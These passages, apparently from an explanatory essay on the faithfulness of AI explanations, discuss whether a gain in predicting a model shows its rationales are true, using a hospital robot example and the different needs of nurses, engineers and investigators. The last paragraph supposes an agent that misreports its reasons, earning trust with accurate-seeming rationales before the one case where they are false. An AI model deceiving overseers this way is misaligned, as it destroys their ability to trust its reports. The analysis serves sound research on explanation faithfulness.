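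This possibility matters when interpreting a gain in prediction. Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict related cases. Hong and Roth measure much the same thing but warn that an explanation can help and still be post hoc. The hospital example supports their warning, as does the fact that nine tenths of the benefit came from other models' explanations. Some of those explanations may have been true of the predicted model by coincidence, since two models can have similar reasons for the same answer, but the gain does not show which ones were.

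Mayne and colleagues drew their altered questions from real records to keep them realistic, but such records may contain few cases in which two features that usually occur together do not, like the ten trips in the last two rows of the table. An experimenter who edits one feature at a time, as CHIVE often does, can create as many of these cases as needed, but may produce situations that would never occur.

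A true rationale can also fail to help a reader predict the agent. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model's raw weights, which are a perfectly faithful account of what it computes but useless for prediction by a person. A single sentence can have the same problem. If the robot's screen reported that reflections covered 31 percent of the lower right of the camera image, the nurse would know the true cause of this turn, but not whether the robot would do the same in the next corridor.

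A false rationale is enough for the nurse who only wants to keep out of the robot's way, as long as the cleaning schedule stays the same. An engineer who wants the robot to take the shorter route needs the actual cause, because keeping visitors out of the corridor, as the false rationale would suggest, would change nothing. An investigator who has to establish why the robot hit somebody also needs the actual cause, even if the circumstances will never recur. A hospital considering buying the robot needs a rationale that is both true and usable, since its own floors and visiting hours may be different.

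Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open how far their results apply to models that do. An agent with such an incentive could give rationales that predict its behaviour well in every ordinary case, and so earn a reader's trust before the one case in which they are false.
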